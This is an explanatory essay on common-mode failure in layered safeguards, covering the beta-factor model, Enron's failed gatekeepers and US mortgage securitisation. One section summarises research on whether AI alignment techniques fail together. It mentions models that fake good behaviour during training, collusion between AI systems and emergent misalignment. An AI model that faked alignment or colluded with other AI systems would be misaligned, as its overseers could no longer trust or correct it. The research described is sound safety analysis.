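# When one pressure weakens several safeguards at once: cases from finance, medicines and artificial intelligence

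## What a common-mode failure is and what it does to layered safeguards

A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several safeguards fail in the same way. The term comes from reliability engineering. Designers protect a nuclear reactor or chemical plant with several devices, each meant to prevent or limit harm if the others fail, and then have to ask what single event could disable all of them.

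A bank, a drug company or an AI developer can do great harm, and society relies on several protections against it: the firm's own testing, the threat of lawsuits and lost customers, public regulators, and the habits of the people who do the work. If one condition weakens several of these at once, as happened in the 2008 US mortgage crisis according to many accounts, the activity is less safe than the number of protections suggests.

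### Four kinds of safeguard

A restaurant kitchen has all four kinds of safeguard. Technical safeguards are the testing, engineering and internal safety practice of the organisation that creates the risk. In a kitchen, the cook chills the chicken, cooks it through and checks it with a thermometer. Commercial safeguards are financial reasons to be careful, including the demands of buyers and investors. The restaurant's owner knows that a case of food poisoning would bring a lawsuit, a higher insurance premium and bad reviews. The regulatory safeguard is the town's hygiene rules and the inspector who enforces them. Cultural safeguards are norms and habits that make people refuse, object or report. A cook may refuse to serve meat that smells wrong, even when the manager demands it, because decent cooks don't serve bad meat.

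Now suppose that ten restaurants on one street start a price war. Owners cut the hours for cleaning and checking. Customers looking for the cheapest lunch pay less attention to reviews. The town council fears empty shopfronts and asks the inspector to be lenient, and cooks who think their restaurant may close hesitate to send food back. The price war is a shared pressure, meaning a condition outside the layers that acts on more than one of them. It makes each layer somewhat more likely to fail during the same months, even if it destroys none of them.

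### Why engineers stack layers

No single safeguard is reliable enough for a dangerous technology, so engineers use several. The nuclear industry calls this defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels, each a backup for the one before it. Conservative design and good construction prevent most faults. Control and surveillance systems catch the deviations that still occur. Engineered safety features handle the accidents that designers foresaw, accident management limits the severe ones, and emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any radioactive release.

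Zio (2025), in the lecture slides *Dependent Failures*, asks how many copies of a component that fails with probability 0.2 are needed in parallel to reduce the chance of total failure to about one in ten billion. The answer is fourteen or fifteen. He then connects all of them to one power supply, which fails with probability one in 100,000. The system's chance of failure is now at least one in 100,000, about 100,000 times the target, and adding more copies cannot reduce it below that level.

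So the gain from layering safeguards depends on their independence, which the IAEA advisers call a key element of the whole strategy. They single out fire, flooding and earthquakes because one such event can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

The best-known picture of layered defences comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), whose *Human error* compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, applies this to surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is the convention for marking left and right on scans, another is the rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of the records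 and the mark in the operating room.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises the usual reading of the model, in which holes open and close at random and sometimes line up by chance. Reason's account also allows for less accidental alignment. He distinguished active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the hazard, from latent conditions, which come from the decisions of designers, writers of procedures and senior managers and can lie dormant for years. His examples of latent conditions include understaffing and time pressure, and time pressure can affect several slices at once. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, had already argued that culture is uniquely suited to create gaps that line up and to keep them open, because it pervades an organisation.

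### Common mode, coincidence, cascade and the single weak layer

Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components in the same manner because of a single event or cause. Engineers also speak of common-cause failure, where the items share a cause but may fail in different ways. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, says that this second term means different things to different people.

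In institutions, a common-mode failure occurs when one pressure weakens several layers of safeguards. The layers all shift towards the same thing, such as speed or saving money, but they seldom fail identically. An inspector might skip a visit, for example, while a customer stops reading reviews.

*Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides by Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides a shared cause into the root cause, which explains why an item failed, and the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Coupling factors include a shared design, maintenance staff, set of procedures or room. Rausand's example is a set of gas detectors in a production room where the humidity rises. Every detector becomes more likely to fail, but they normally fail at different times, and the interval between failures may be long. Failures can therefore share a cause without being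 simultaneous.

Three other patterns can look much like a common-mode failure from outside. One is coincidence, as when the thermometer has a flat battery, the inspector is ill and the most experienced cook has just retired. An earlier paper by Reason described several major accidents in roughly this way, as diverse causal sequences that met, each necessary but none sufficient by itself. Unrelated failures coincide about as often as multiplying their separate probabilities predicts, while a shared pressure makes failures coincide more often.

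In a cascade, the failure of one layer causes the next to fail. Zio contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a common cause, with the 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America, where each failure put more load on the components still running. Formal definitions also separate the two. The entry *Common Cause Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary that reproduces international standards, requires that the failures "are not consequences of each other", and NRC's *Item C-13*, a safety issue on the US nuclear regulator's list, names domino effects separately from common-mode failures. The remedies differ too, because repairing the first layer stops a cascade, but when layers share a common pressure, repairing one leaves the rest as weak as they were.

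In the last pattern, only one layer is weak. If the inspector is lazy and everything else works, few customers fall ill. Inquiries after a disaster often find one scandalous failure, but we can infer little from that finding alone about whether the other layers failed, let alone why.

The nuclear industry has had to apply these ideas to its own institutions. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017) described three layers: the industry, the regulator, and stakeholders including workers, the public and parliament. It said that no common-mode failure should be able to affect all three. Japan had an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews, including one of the regulator in 2007. The IAEA attributed their joint failure to a basic assumption that Japanese plants were already safe,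 which made organisations and their staff reluctant to challenge the level of safety.

A shared belief differs from competition, but it can affect the layers in a similar way, since each had its own chance to object and the same reason not to. The account does not rule out a cascade, because the same IAEA advisers describe how the habits of regulator and industry shape each other. The regulator may have relaxed partly because the operators had.

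### The beta-factor model

Engineers often cannot list every cause that two devices might share, so they put a single number on all of them together. The most common way to do this is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause which disables all the safeguards at once. Two similar safeguards then both fail with probability

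((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the other term covers failures with a shared cause. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the squared term is 0.000081 and the shared term is 0.001, for a total of about 0.0011. If the failures were fully independent, the total would be 0.0001. When one failure in ten has a shared cause, a double failure is therefore about eleven times as likely, and nearly all of that probability comes from the shared term.

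Adding more safeguards after that helps little. A third reduces the separate-failure term almost to zero but leaves βQ unchanged, so the probability of total failure falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Reducing it further requires lowering β or Q.

For real equipment, Zio gives a β of 10% for a first, deliberately cautious screening. Rausand reports that the international standard IEC 61508 produces values between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process their signals. Engineers using the standard estimate β by answering about forty yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, different technology, different maintenance staff, training and safety culture. Common-cause events are rare, so good statistics are hard to get even for machines, and for a regulator or a profession there is no comparable record of tests from which to estimate β.

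The beta-factor model is also crude in a way that matters for institutions, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every item or none. In both Rausand's humid room and a price war, some layers can fail while others hold. The binomial failure rate model, which Zio also describes, fits these cases better. It assumes that shocks hit the system at some average rate and that, during a shock, each component fails with probability p, independently of the others. When p is 1, it reduces to the beta-factor model.

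### Four layers under one pressure

A similar example shows what a shared pressure can do to layered safeguards. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any industry.

Take four layers, each of which fails in 10% of cases. If they are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that pressure is high 20% of the time. While it is high, each layer fails with probability 0.4, and otherwise with probability 0.025. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. An auditor who examined any one layer over a long period would notice nothing wrong with its average. But all four now fail together with probability

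0.2 × 0.4⁴ + 0.8 × 0.025⁴ ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51% of cases, 51 times as often as before.

No layer causes another to fail in this example. At any given level of pressure the layers fail independently, and the whole effect arises because high pressure makes all of them more likely to fail. An observer who learns that one layer has failed should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that a particular other layer has failed too from 10% to about 33%. A record without failures is weak evidence of safety because it may come from calm periods, when all four layers fail together in about four of every ten million cases. Under high pressure, they fail together in about one case in forty.

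The example also bears on what a fifth layer is worth.

| Layers | Share of cases in which all fail |
|---|---|
| Four, independent | 0.01% |
| Four, all under the same pressure | 0.51% |
| Five, all under the same pressure | 0.20% |
| Five, with the fifth out of the pressure's reach | 0.05% |

A new layer cuts joint failure only 2.5-fold if it is under the same pressure as the others, but tenfold if the pressure does not reach it and it fails a steady 10% of the time. An independent layer could therefore fail in 40% of cases and still add as much protection as a pressured layer that fails in 10%. A mediocre but independent body may add more protection than a competent one that depends on the same money or people as the existing layers.

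The effect depends on how much the pressure raises each layer's chance of failure. Suppose it raises that chance only to 14%, from 9% in calm times. The average is still 10%, and all four layers fail together only about 1.3 times as often as independent ones would. To explain a disaster by a shared pressure, one must therefore show that the pressure made each layer much more likely to fail, not just that it existed and affected several layers.

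### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this question for the technical layer of AI safety. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend and avoid harm. Developers increasingly expect that no single technique will be enough and speak of defence in depth instead. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, the same as with a single technique, so the other nine add no protection.

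Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see which case is closer to the truth. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. A variant replaces the raters with another AI system, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three share almost all their weaknesses. All three may fail if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations. They are also all vulnerable to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure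 code, makes a model behave badly in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback differs from the other two mainly in that AI systems cannot corrupt it by colluding with each other.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, is not vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai think that combining the two, if it works, would cover almost all of the seven conditions. The approaches with the fewest shared weaknesses, such as a proposed "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act, are the most expensive or reduce performance the most. Dung and Mai call this burden a safety tax, and they expect private laboratories to refuse the highest safety taxes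 for fear of falling behind. If they are right, competition both reduces the amount of safety work and steers companies towards techniques with lower safety taxes, which tend to fail together.

These judgements rest on argument, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Some are shaky. For example, they list iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as prone to neither deception nor collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

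Experiments on software also show that using different programmers or different models does not guarantee different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus examined 48 programs that five coding agents, running on 23 different models, had written in three languages to one specification. They found substantial common-mode failure. The study repeated a 1980s experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which human programmers worked separately but their errors coincided more often than they would have if they were independent.

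Dung and Mai compared only techniques that shape the system itself. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, along with the ways safety depends on people and institutions. They consider these promising additions to a defence in depth because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. Difference in kind is a reasonable sign of independence, but it doesn't guarantee it. For example, a court and a training method work in entirely different ways, but commercial pressure may still affect both.

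### Competition and the outer layers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, starts with the outer layers of safeguards. It argues that firms in most industries have three sources of incentive to make products safe. Customers pay less for dangerous products and avoid firms with a bad reputation. Liability law makes firms pay for the harm they cause. Regulation covers much of the harm that buyers cannot judge for themselves or that falls on people who never bought the product. Many people in companies also do not want to hurt anyone, but the paper mostly sets this motive aside to study a worst case.

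They find each source weaker for AI. Customers cannot tell how safe a complex model is. The companies may not know either, so they may be overconfident. Much of the harm could fall on third parties, be too diffuse to attribute to one firm, or exceed what any firm or insurer could pay. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail.

Competition then weakens the safeguards that remain. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains most. If one cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once all have done so, they are in roughly the same places as before, but their products are riskier. This is a collective action problem, because each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if nobody had cut.

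Askell and colleagues raise the obvious objection that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation, though not the only possible one, is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures, and together raise the minimum level of safety to one the public accepts. They grant that their argument needs at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and that later entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules.

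In this argument, competition erodes only the technical safeguard, while the commercial and regulatory safeguards either set a floor or are too weak to do so. This would be a common-mode failure only if competition also lowered the floor. Askell and colleagues mention one way this could happen. AI companies can move easily between countries, so national rules may lead governments to compete for them. They add in a note that such competition sometimes raises standards.

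Their account also contains an explanation other than competition for weak safeguards around AI. Customers, developers and regulators are all ignorant of what AI systems will do, and they would be even if the industry had only one company. Anyone who blames competition has to show that it weakened the safeguards in ways that ignorance alone would not have.

### What a case must show

Some competition and overwork are nearly always present, so after a disaster people can easily blame either one for everything that went wrong. Three tests make that claim harder to justify.

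To attribute the weakening of several layers to one pressure, there must be evidence of when the pressure rose and that each layer weakened afterwards. The layers need not have weakened in the same month, as Rausand's gas detectors show. A pressure that had been just as strong for decades cannot explain why the layers held for so long and then gave way. The case is stronger if the pressure later eased and the layers recovered.

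An explanation that blames a shared pressure must also show how that pressure reached each weakened layer. This path is the institutional version of a coupling factor, and documents or witnesses should be able to confirm it. It could be a budget cut, a fee that depended on approval, a deadline, or a job offer from the other side. If no one can find a path, the layer may have been weak for other reasons. Layers that held should be examined in the same way, because the pressure may never have reached them.

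The remaining test is whether the later layer would have failed even if the earlier one had been sound. If not, the failure was a simple cascade. The order of events helps answer this, as do comparisons with firms or places where the first layer stayed strong under the same pressure. The best evidence is often what people knew. An inspector who passes a dirty kitchen because the cook showed her a false temperature log has failed through a cascade. If she saw the dirt and passed the kitchen anyway because the council wanted the street to stay open, the pressure reached her directly.

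## Enron and the failure of auditors, analysts, lawyers and directors

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, the largest US company to have done so at the time. For years its managers had used misleading accounts to hide debts and losses, although several groups outside management were responsible for noticing. These groups included the board of directors and gatekeepers, the private professionals and firms whose approval others rely on. In Enron's case, the gatekeepers were an auditor, law firms, stock analysts and credit rating agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was a further check.

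The inquiry by Enron's own board blamed "failures at many levels by many people", according to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, reached a similar conclusion about people outside the company. Much of the later debate has been about whether these failures had one cause.

### How Enron hid its debts

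Enron grew by trading natural gas after deregulation, then expanded into power plants, water and broadband. Many of these ventures failed and cost billions of dollars, yet Enron's revenues rose from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*.

To hide the damage, Enron used special purpose entities, companies that a sponsor creates for a limited purpose such as holding one asset. Accounting rules let the sponsor leave an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. Enron left out the debts of entities that did not meet these conditions. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, also ran the LJM partnerships, which traded with Enron, so he had an interest in both sides of the deals. Other entities, the "Raptors", supposedly protected Enron against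 losses on its investments, but they depended on Enron's own shares and would fail if those shares fell far enough. The board's inquiry concluded that the partnerships seemed "designed to accomplish favorable financial statement results", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Enron also booked an estimated $7 billion to $8 billion of loans as commodity trades.

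Enron went bankrupt less than seven weeks after the partnerships became news. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs tracked the recommendations of analysts at fifteen brokerages over that period.

| Date in 2001 | Event | Analysts rating Enron "buy" or "strong buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A week before the chief executive resigns | 13 of 15 |
| 17 October | The *Wall Street Journal* exposes Fastow's partnerships | 15 |
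| 24 October | Fastow leaves his post | 12 |
| 31 October | Enron announces a formal SEC investigation | 10 |
| 8 November | Enron says it will restate more than four years of accounts | 10 |
| 28 November | Enron's debt falls to junk status and a rescue merger collapses | 4 |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy | 1 |

### What each gatekeeper knew

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also helped to structure the Raptors, so it was partly auditing its own work. Its partners recorded their doubts about "form over substance transactions" in a risk analysis. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep Enron, whose accounting they considered aggressive, as a client, and they decided to keep it. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia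 University, told Multinational Monitor (2002) that the auditors withdrew their approval of the accounts only about a month before Enron failed.

Most of the analysts worked for banks that earned fees from Enron, which made about thirty securities offerings in 2000 and 2001. According to a memorandum by Merrill Lynch bankers, Enron threatened in 1998 to withhold business because the bank rated its shares poorly. The bank's analyst soon left, and a replacement immediately raised the rating to "buy". Four analysts who testified to the Senate denied that such ties had influenced them and said that Enron had misled them like everyone else. But the bias extended beyond Enron. In 2001 less than 2% of brokerage analysts' recommendations were to sell.

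The three main rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November, four days before the bankruptcy. They could ask for confidential figures, and Standard & Poor's had already been adding $2 billion to $4 billion of off-balance-sheet obligations back into its calculations. On 2 November, six days before Enron announced the restatement, a Standard & Poor's managing director said he had great confidence that there were no more surprises. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' hearing *Rating the Raters*, Senator Joseph Lieberman concluded that the agencies seemed to have known no more than people following Enron in the newspapers.

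The Senate committee's staff blamed the rating agencies' failure on poor diligence. They doubted that the cause was companies paying for their own ratings. Enron had little choice but to buy ratings from a handful of agencies, so the agencies had little need to please it. The agencies' position in mortgage finance a few years later was different.

Outside lawyers supplied legal opinions that some of Enron's deals needed, and they also had a late chance to raise the alarm. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to warn the chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the accounting. Enron asked its regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on some of the deals, to look into her concerns. The firm agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting, and in October it advised that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors.

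The directors had less excuse than the analysts. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and Andersen had warned the board about high-risk accounting. In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the directors had knowingly allowed this accounting and had approved Fastow's partnerships despite the obvious conflict of interest. The directors replied that management had concealed key facts. Still, they met only about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated deals. Each received pay worth about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the average for a listed US company.

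### Coffee's explanation

In *Understanding Enron* (2002), Coffee argued that Enron was too odd a company to prove by itself that anything was wrong with the system, but he thought it a good example of how gatekeepers fail. He argued that in the 1990s, gatekeepers who went along with managers' misbehaviour faced a lower expected cost from lawsuits and could expect a larger gain.

Changes in the law reduced the risk of being sued for securities fraud. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* that investors could not sue people under the main federal ban on securities fraud for merely aiding and abetting a fraud. The ruling helped lawyers and bankers most, since they usually work on statements that somebody else issues. Auditors sign their own opinion, so investors could still sue them for it.

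The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave auditors more protection from investors' lawsuits. Investors now had to set out specific facts that pointed strongly to fraudulent intent, usually before they could obtain any internal documents. A defendant who had not knowingly broken the law would generally pay only its own share of the losses. Previously it might have had to pay the other defendants' shares too, a serious danger for an auditor whose client had gone bankrupt. The act let the SEC pursue those who knowingly aided a fraud, but this left more of the enforcement to an agency with a small staff.

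Meanwhile, gatekeepers had more to gain from going along with managers. Accounting firms were selling more consulting to the companies they audited, so managers could punish a strict auditor by cutting its consulting contract, without attracting the attention that a dismissal would. Executives also received more of their pay in stock options, which gave them more reason to report high profits and to press the gatekeepers to approve them.

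In *What Caused Enron?*, Coffee (2004) asks why so many scandals came to light between late 2001 and the first half of 2002. He criticises the explanation that business morality had declined, arguing that people who offer it usually infer the decline from the scandals it is meant to explain. Changes in liability and pay, by contrast, can be dated and checked against events. The dates fit Enron fairly well. The legal changes came in 1994 and 1995, and the alleged fraud began by 1997 at the latest and grew in 1999 and 2000.

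Coffee's main evidence that the problem went beyond Enron is the rise in earnings restatements, in which companies correct profits they have already published. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reports three restatements in 1981 and 270 in 2001. Each of the five largest accounting firms had audited at least one company with a major accounting failure, which makes it hard to blame a bad culture at Andersen alone. However, the number of restatements is an imperfect measure, because it also rises when a regulator gets stricter about accounts, as the SEC was trying to do after 1998.

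Some Andersen partners had more reason than the firm as a whole to risk its reputation to keep Enron as a client. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but a partner whose career depended on the account had a lot to lose if Enron left, and would share the damage from a bad audit with thousands of colleagues.

### The fight over auditors' consulting

The SEC had tried to remove this conflict of interest before Enron fell. In June 2000, under its chairman Arthur Levitt, it proposed to ban auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited. The accounting profession and members of Congress objected strongly, and Levitt later said that some of those members had threatened the agency's funding. In September, Lay wrote to Levitt to oppose the rule. David Duncan, a former Andersen partner, later testified that he and an Andersen lobbyist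 had enlisted Lay to write it.

The SEC gave up most of the bans. Its final rule, in November 2000, mainly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. Consulting work had given accounting firms fees to protect and clients who could help them fight the rule, so it weakened regulation as well as audits.

Opponents of a ban also had a respectable argument. Harvey Pitt, Levitt's successor, still opposed a ban after Enron's collapse and said that firms confined to auditing would produce worse audits, according to Investment Executive's *SEC mulls curbs on credit agencies*. Congress disagreed and passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibited many of the services the SEC had wanted to ban.

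Lobbying does not account for everything the SEC missed, and a shortage of staff may be as good an explanation as political pressure. SEC staff reviewed none of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997. At the time, they reviewed few companies' reports and relied on private auditors to check the figures. Levitt had warned in 1998 that managers, auditors and analysts were playing "a game of nods and winks", so the agency had reason to doubt those auditors.

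### Was it the stock-market bubble?

Coffee also discusses a rival explanation. Share prices rose so fast in the late 1990s that investors may have stopped caring whether auditors were strict or analysts were honest. Gatekeepers would then have had less reason to protect their reputations for care, even if the law had stayed the same. Restatements would have increased at about the same time under either explanation, so they cannot be used to tell which is right.

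Enron's shares dropped from $90.75 in August 2000 to about $25 at the end of September 2001, yet analysts remained almost unanimous in recommending them. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell from about 1500 to 1100 in the two years to January 2002, and the average recommendation on its members was still "buy". If enthusiasm for rising shares had been the only problem, the analysts should have become more cautious when prices fell. But their banks still wanted business from the companies the analysts rated.

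People with other sources of income also judged Enron more critically during the same boom. Six of eight independent investment newsletters recommended selling before November 2001. In May 2001, the research firm Off Wall Street told clients that the shares were worth half their price of nearly $60 and pointed to the deals with Fastow's partnership. The investor James Chanos had been betting since November 2000 that the shares would fall.

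This favours Coffee's explanation of why the analysts failed, though the bubble surely made things worse by increasing the value of stock options and the fees from selling shares. The explanation is less persuasive for the rating agencies, which had weaker conflicts of interest but also failed.

Deakin and Konzelmann (2003) argue in *Learning from Enron* that the debate puts too much weight on monitoring, and that the board's real mistake was to misunderstand the risks in Enron's business plan. That may explain why the business failed, but it would not explain why so many people approved its accounts.

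### Did everyone just rely on the audit?

Some of the evidence fits a cascade, in which the other gatekeepers failed simply because they trusted Andersen, and an honest audit would have prevented most of the failures. On 19 October the Credit Suisse First Boston analyst Curt Launer defended the partnerships partly because Enron's board, auditors and lawyers had examined them. Vinson & Elkins left the accounting to Andersen, and the SEC did no audits of its own. If Andersen had refused to sign the accounts in early 2001, much of the hidden debt would probably have come out then.

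Several of those who failed had seen signs of trouble despite the audit. Andersen itself had warned the directors. In March 2001, analysts who believed in Enron admitted to *Fortune* magazine that they could not work out how it made its money. Chanos and Off Wall Street had reached their conclusions from the same public filings the analysts used.

When Enron disowned years of audited accounts on 8 November, ten analysts kept their "buy" ratings. This is weaker evidence against a cascade than it appears, because news of a merger with Dynegy, a rival energy company, came out at almost the same time. The analysts said they had expected the merger to save Enron, and the rating agencies gave it as their reason for waiting.

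Money from Enron seems to have reached the auditor, the analysts' employers and the directors by separate paths, so common-mode failure describes those three cases well. Reliance on other people's checking better explains the failures of the lawyers, the rating agencies and the SEC. The people who raised the alarm in public, including journalists, independent researchers and investors betting against the shares, did not depend on Enron for business. They had no power to correct its accounts, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting in October helped bring on the final crisis.

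### The end of Arthur Andersen

Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice. Clients had been leaving since the indictment in March, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in August. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

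People still disagree about what other auditors should have learned from Andersen's collapse. It showed that even a huge accounting firm could lose its clients within months, which ought to frighten the rest. But Andersen was convicted of destroying documents, not of approving false accounts, and most of the employees who lost their jobs had never worked for Enron. The collapse also left only four firms able to audit most of the largest companies, so prosecutors had good reason to avoid destroying another. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department deferred prosecution, and KPMG paid $456 million and stayed in business.

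## US mortgage securities before 2008

A few years after gatekeepers failed at a single company, Enron, lenders, banks, rating agencies and regulators let through millions of bad loans in the US mortgage market. House prices peaked in 2006 and then fell, borrowers defaulted, and the losses spread through securities that investors had bought believing they were safe. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the government rescued the insurer AIG. By early 2011 about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

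Congress appointed the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis. *All In*, a chapter of its 2011 report, contains much of the evidence on how lenders and banks checked loans.

### From home loan to rated security

A bank that keeps a home loan loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has good reason to choose borrowers carefully. Securitisation passes most of that risk to others. A lender sells its loans to an investment bank, which pools thousands of them in a separate legal entity. The entity pays for the loans by selling securities to investors, who then receive the borrowers' monthly payments.

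The securities come in slices called tranches. Suppose a pool holds $500 million of loans and the top tranche is worth $400 million. The lower tranches absorb losses first, so investors in the top tranche lose nothing unless the pool loses more than $100 million. This lets a rating agency give the top tranche AAA, its highest grade, even if many of the loans are risky. Investors accept a lower return on AAA securities, so a bank earns more when a larger share of the pool gets that grade.

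Lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks collected them from many pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), divided those into tranches again, and obtained AAA ratings for most of the result. Those ratings were justified only if the tranches inside a CDO were unlikely to fail together, but a nationwide fall in house prices could make them do so.

Several safeguards stood between a bad loan and an investor.

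| Where it applied | Safeguard | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Lender grants the loan | Underwriting: checks on income, debts and the value of the house | Technical |
| Investment bank buys a pool | Outside inspection of a sample of loans | Technical |
| Bank decides what to buy and keep | Risk officers who can refuse | Technical |
| Bank sells the securities | Credit ratings | Commercial |
| After the sale | Sellers' duty to buy back faulty loans, and lawsuits | Commercial |
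| Every step | Bank supervisors, the SEC and law enforcement | Regulatory |
| Every step | Professional norms against passing on bad loans | Cultural |

Almost everyone in this chain earned more by doing more business. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, lenders collected fees for pooling and selling loans, and investment banks collected fees for designing the securities, getting them rated and selling them. A firm that turned down a doubtful deal lost the fee, and a rival was usually willing to take the deal. Competition for volume and fees is therefore the obvious candidate for a shared pressure, but it would have had to affect each safeguard in a different way.

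### How carefully lenders screened borrowers

New Century was the second-largest lender in the subprime market, which served people with weak credit records. Two of its departments checked the loans it made. One found severe errors, including breaches of state law. Brad Morrice, later the chief executive, recommended removing these findings from the figures that tracked loan performance, and the company then dissolved the department. The other, internal audit, gave the loan production department an "unsatisfactory" rating in seven of nine reviews, and the head of the lending business cut the auditors' budget. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that the examiner in New Century's bankruptcy blamed "a brazen obsession with increasing loan originations".

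In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar effect across the market. They used the FICO score, a number that summarises a person's credit history. They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans to people who scored at least 620, a rule of thumb that came from the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619. But investors saw only recorded facts such as the score, so a lender who could easily sell the first borrower's loan had less reason to find out whether, say, that person's job was secure.

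In a sample of more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006, Keys and colleagues found that, among loans for which borrowers had supplied few documents, more than twice as many were securitised just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The difference was roughly half to one percentage point, or 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%. Among fully documented loans, where lenders had less left to find out, defaults did not differ significantly at the corresponding cutoff of 600.

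Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), argued that the comparison does not measure the effect of securitisation. In their view, lenders adopted the 620 rule because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told them to look harder at applicants below that score, so lenders would have been less careful above it even with loans they meant to keep. Keys and colleagues relied mainly on data that covered only securitised loans, so they could not tell what share of all loans lenders had sold. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included the loans lenders kept. The number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620, but the share sold to investors did not. Lenders also kept treating borrowers differently at the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for these securities had shut down.

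Keys and colleagues replied that the rebuttal mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms would. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their main samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Bubb and Kaufman's argument seems stronger, since the original design works only if a loan becomes easier to sell at 620. Other evidence supports the wider hypothesis. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) compared securitised loans with loans that banks kept, and found that the rate and speed of securitisation affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers who provided few documents.

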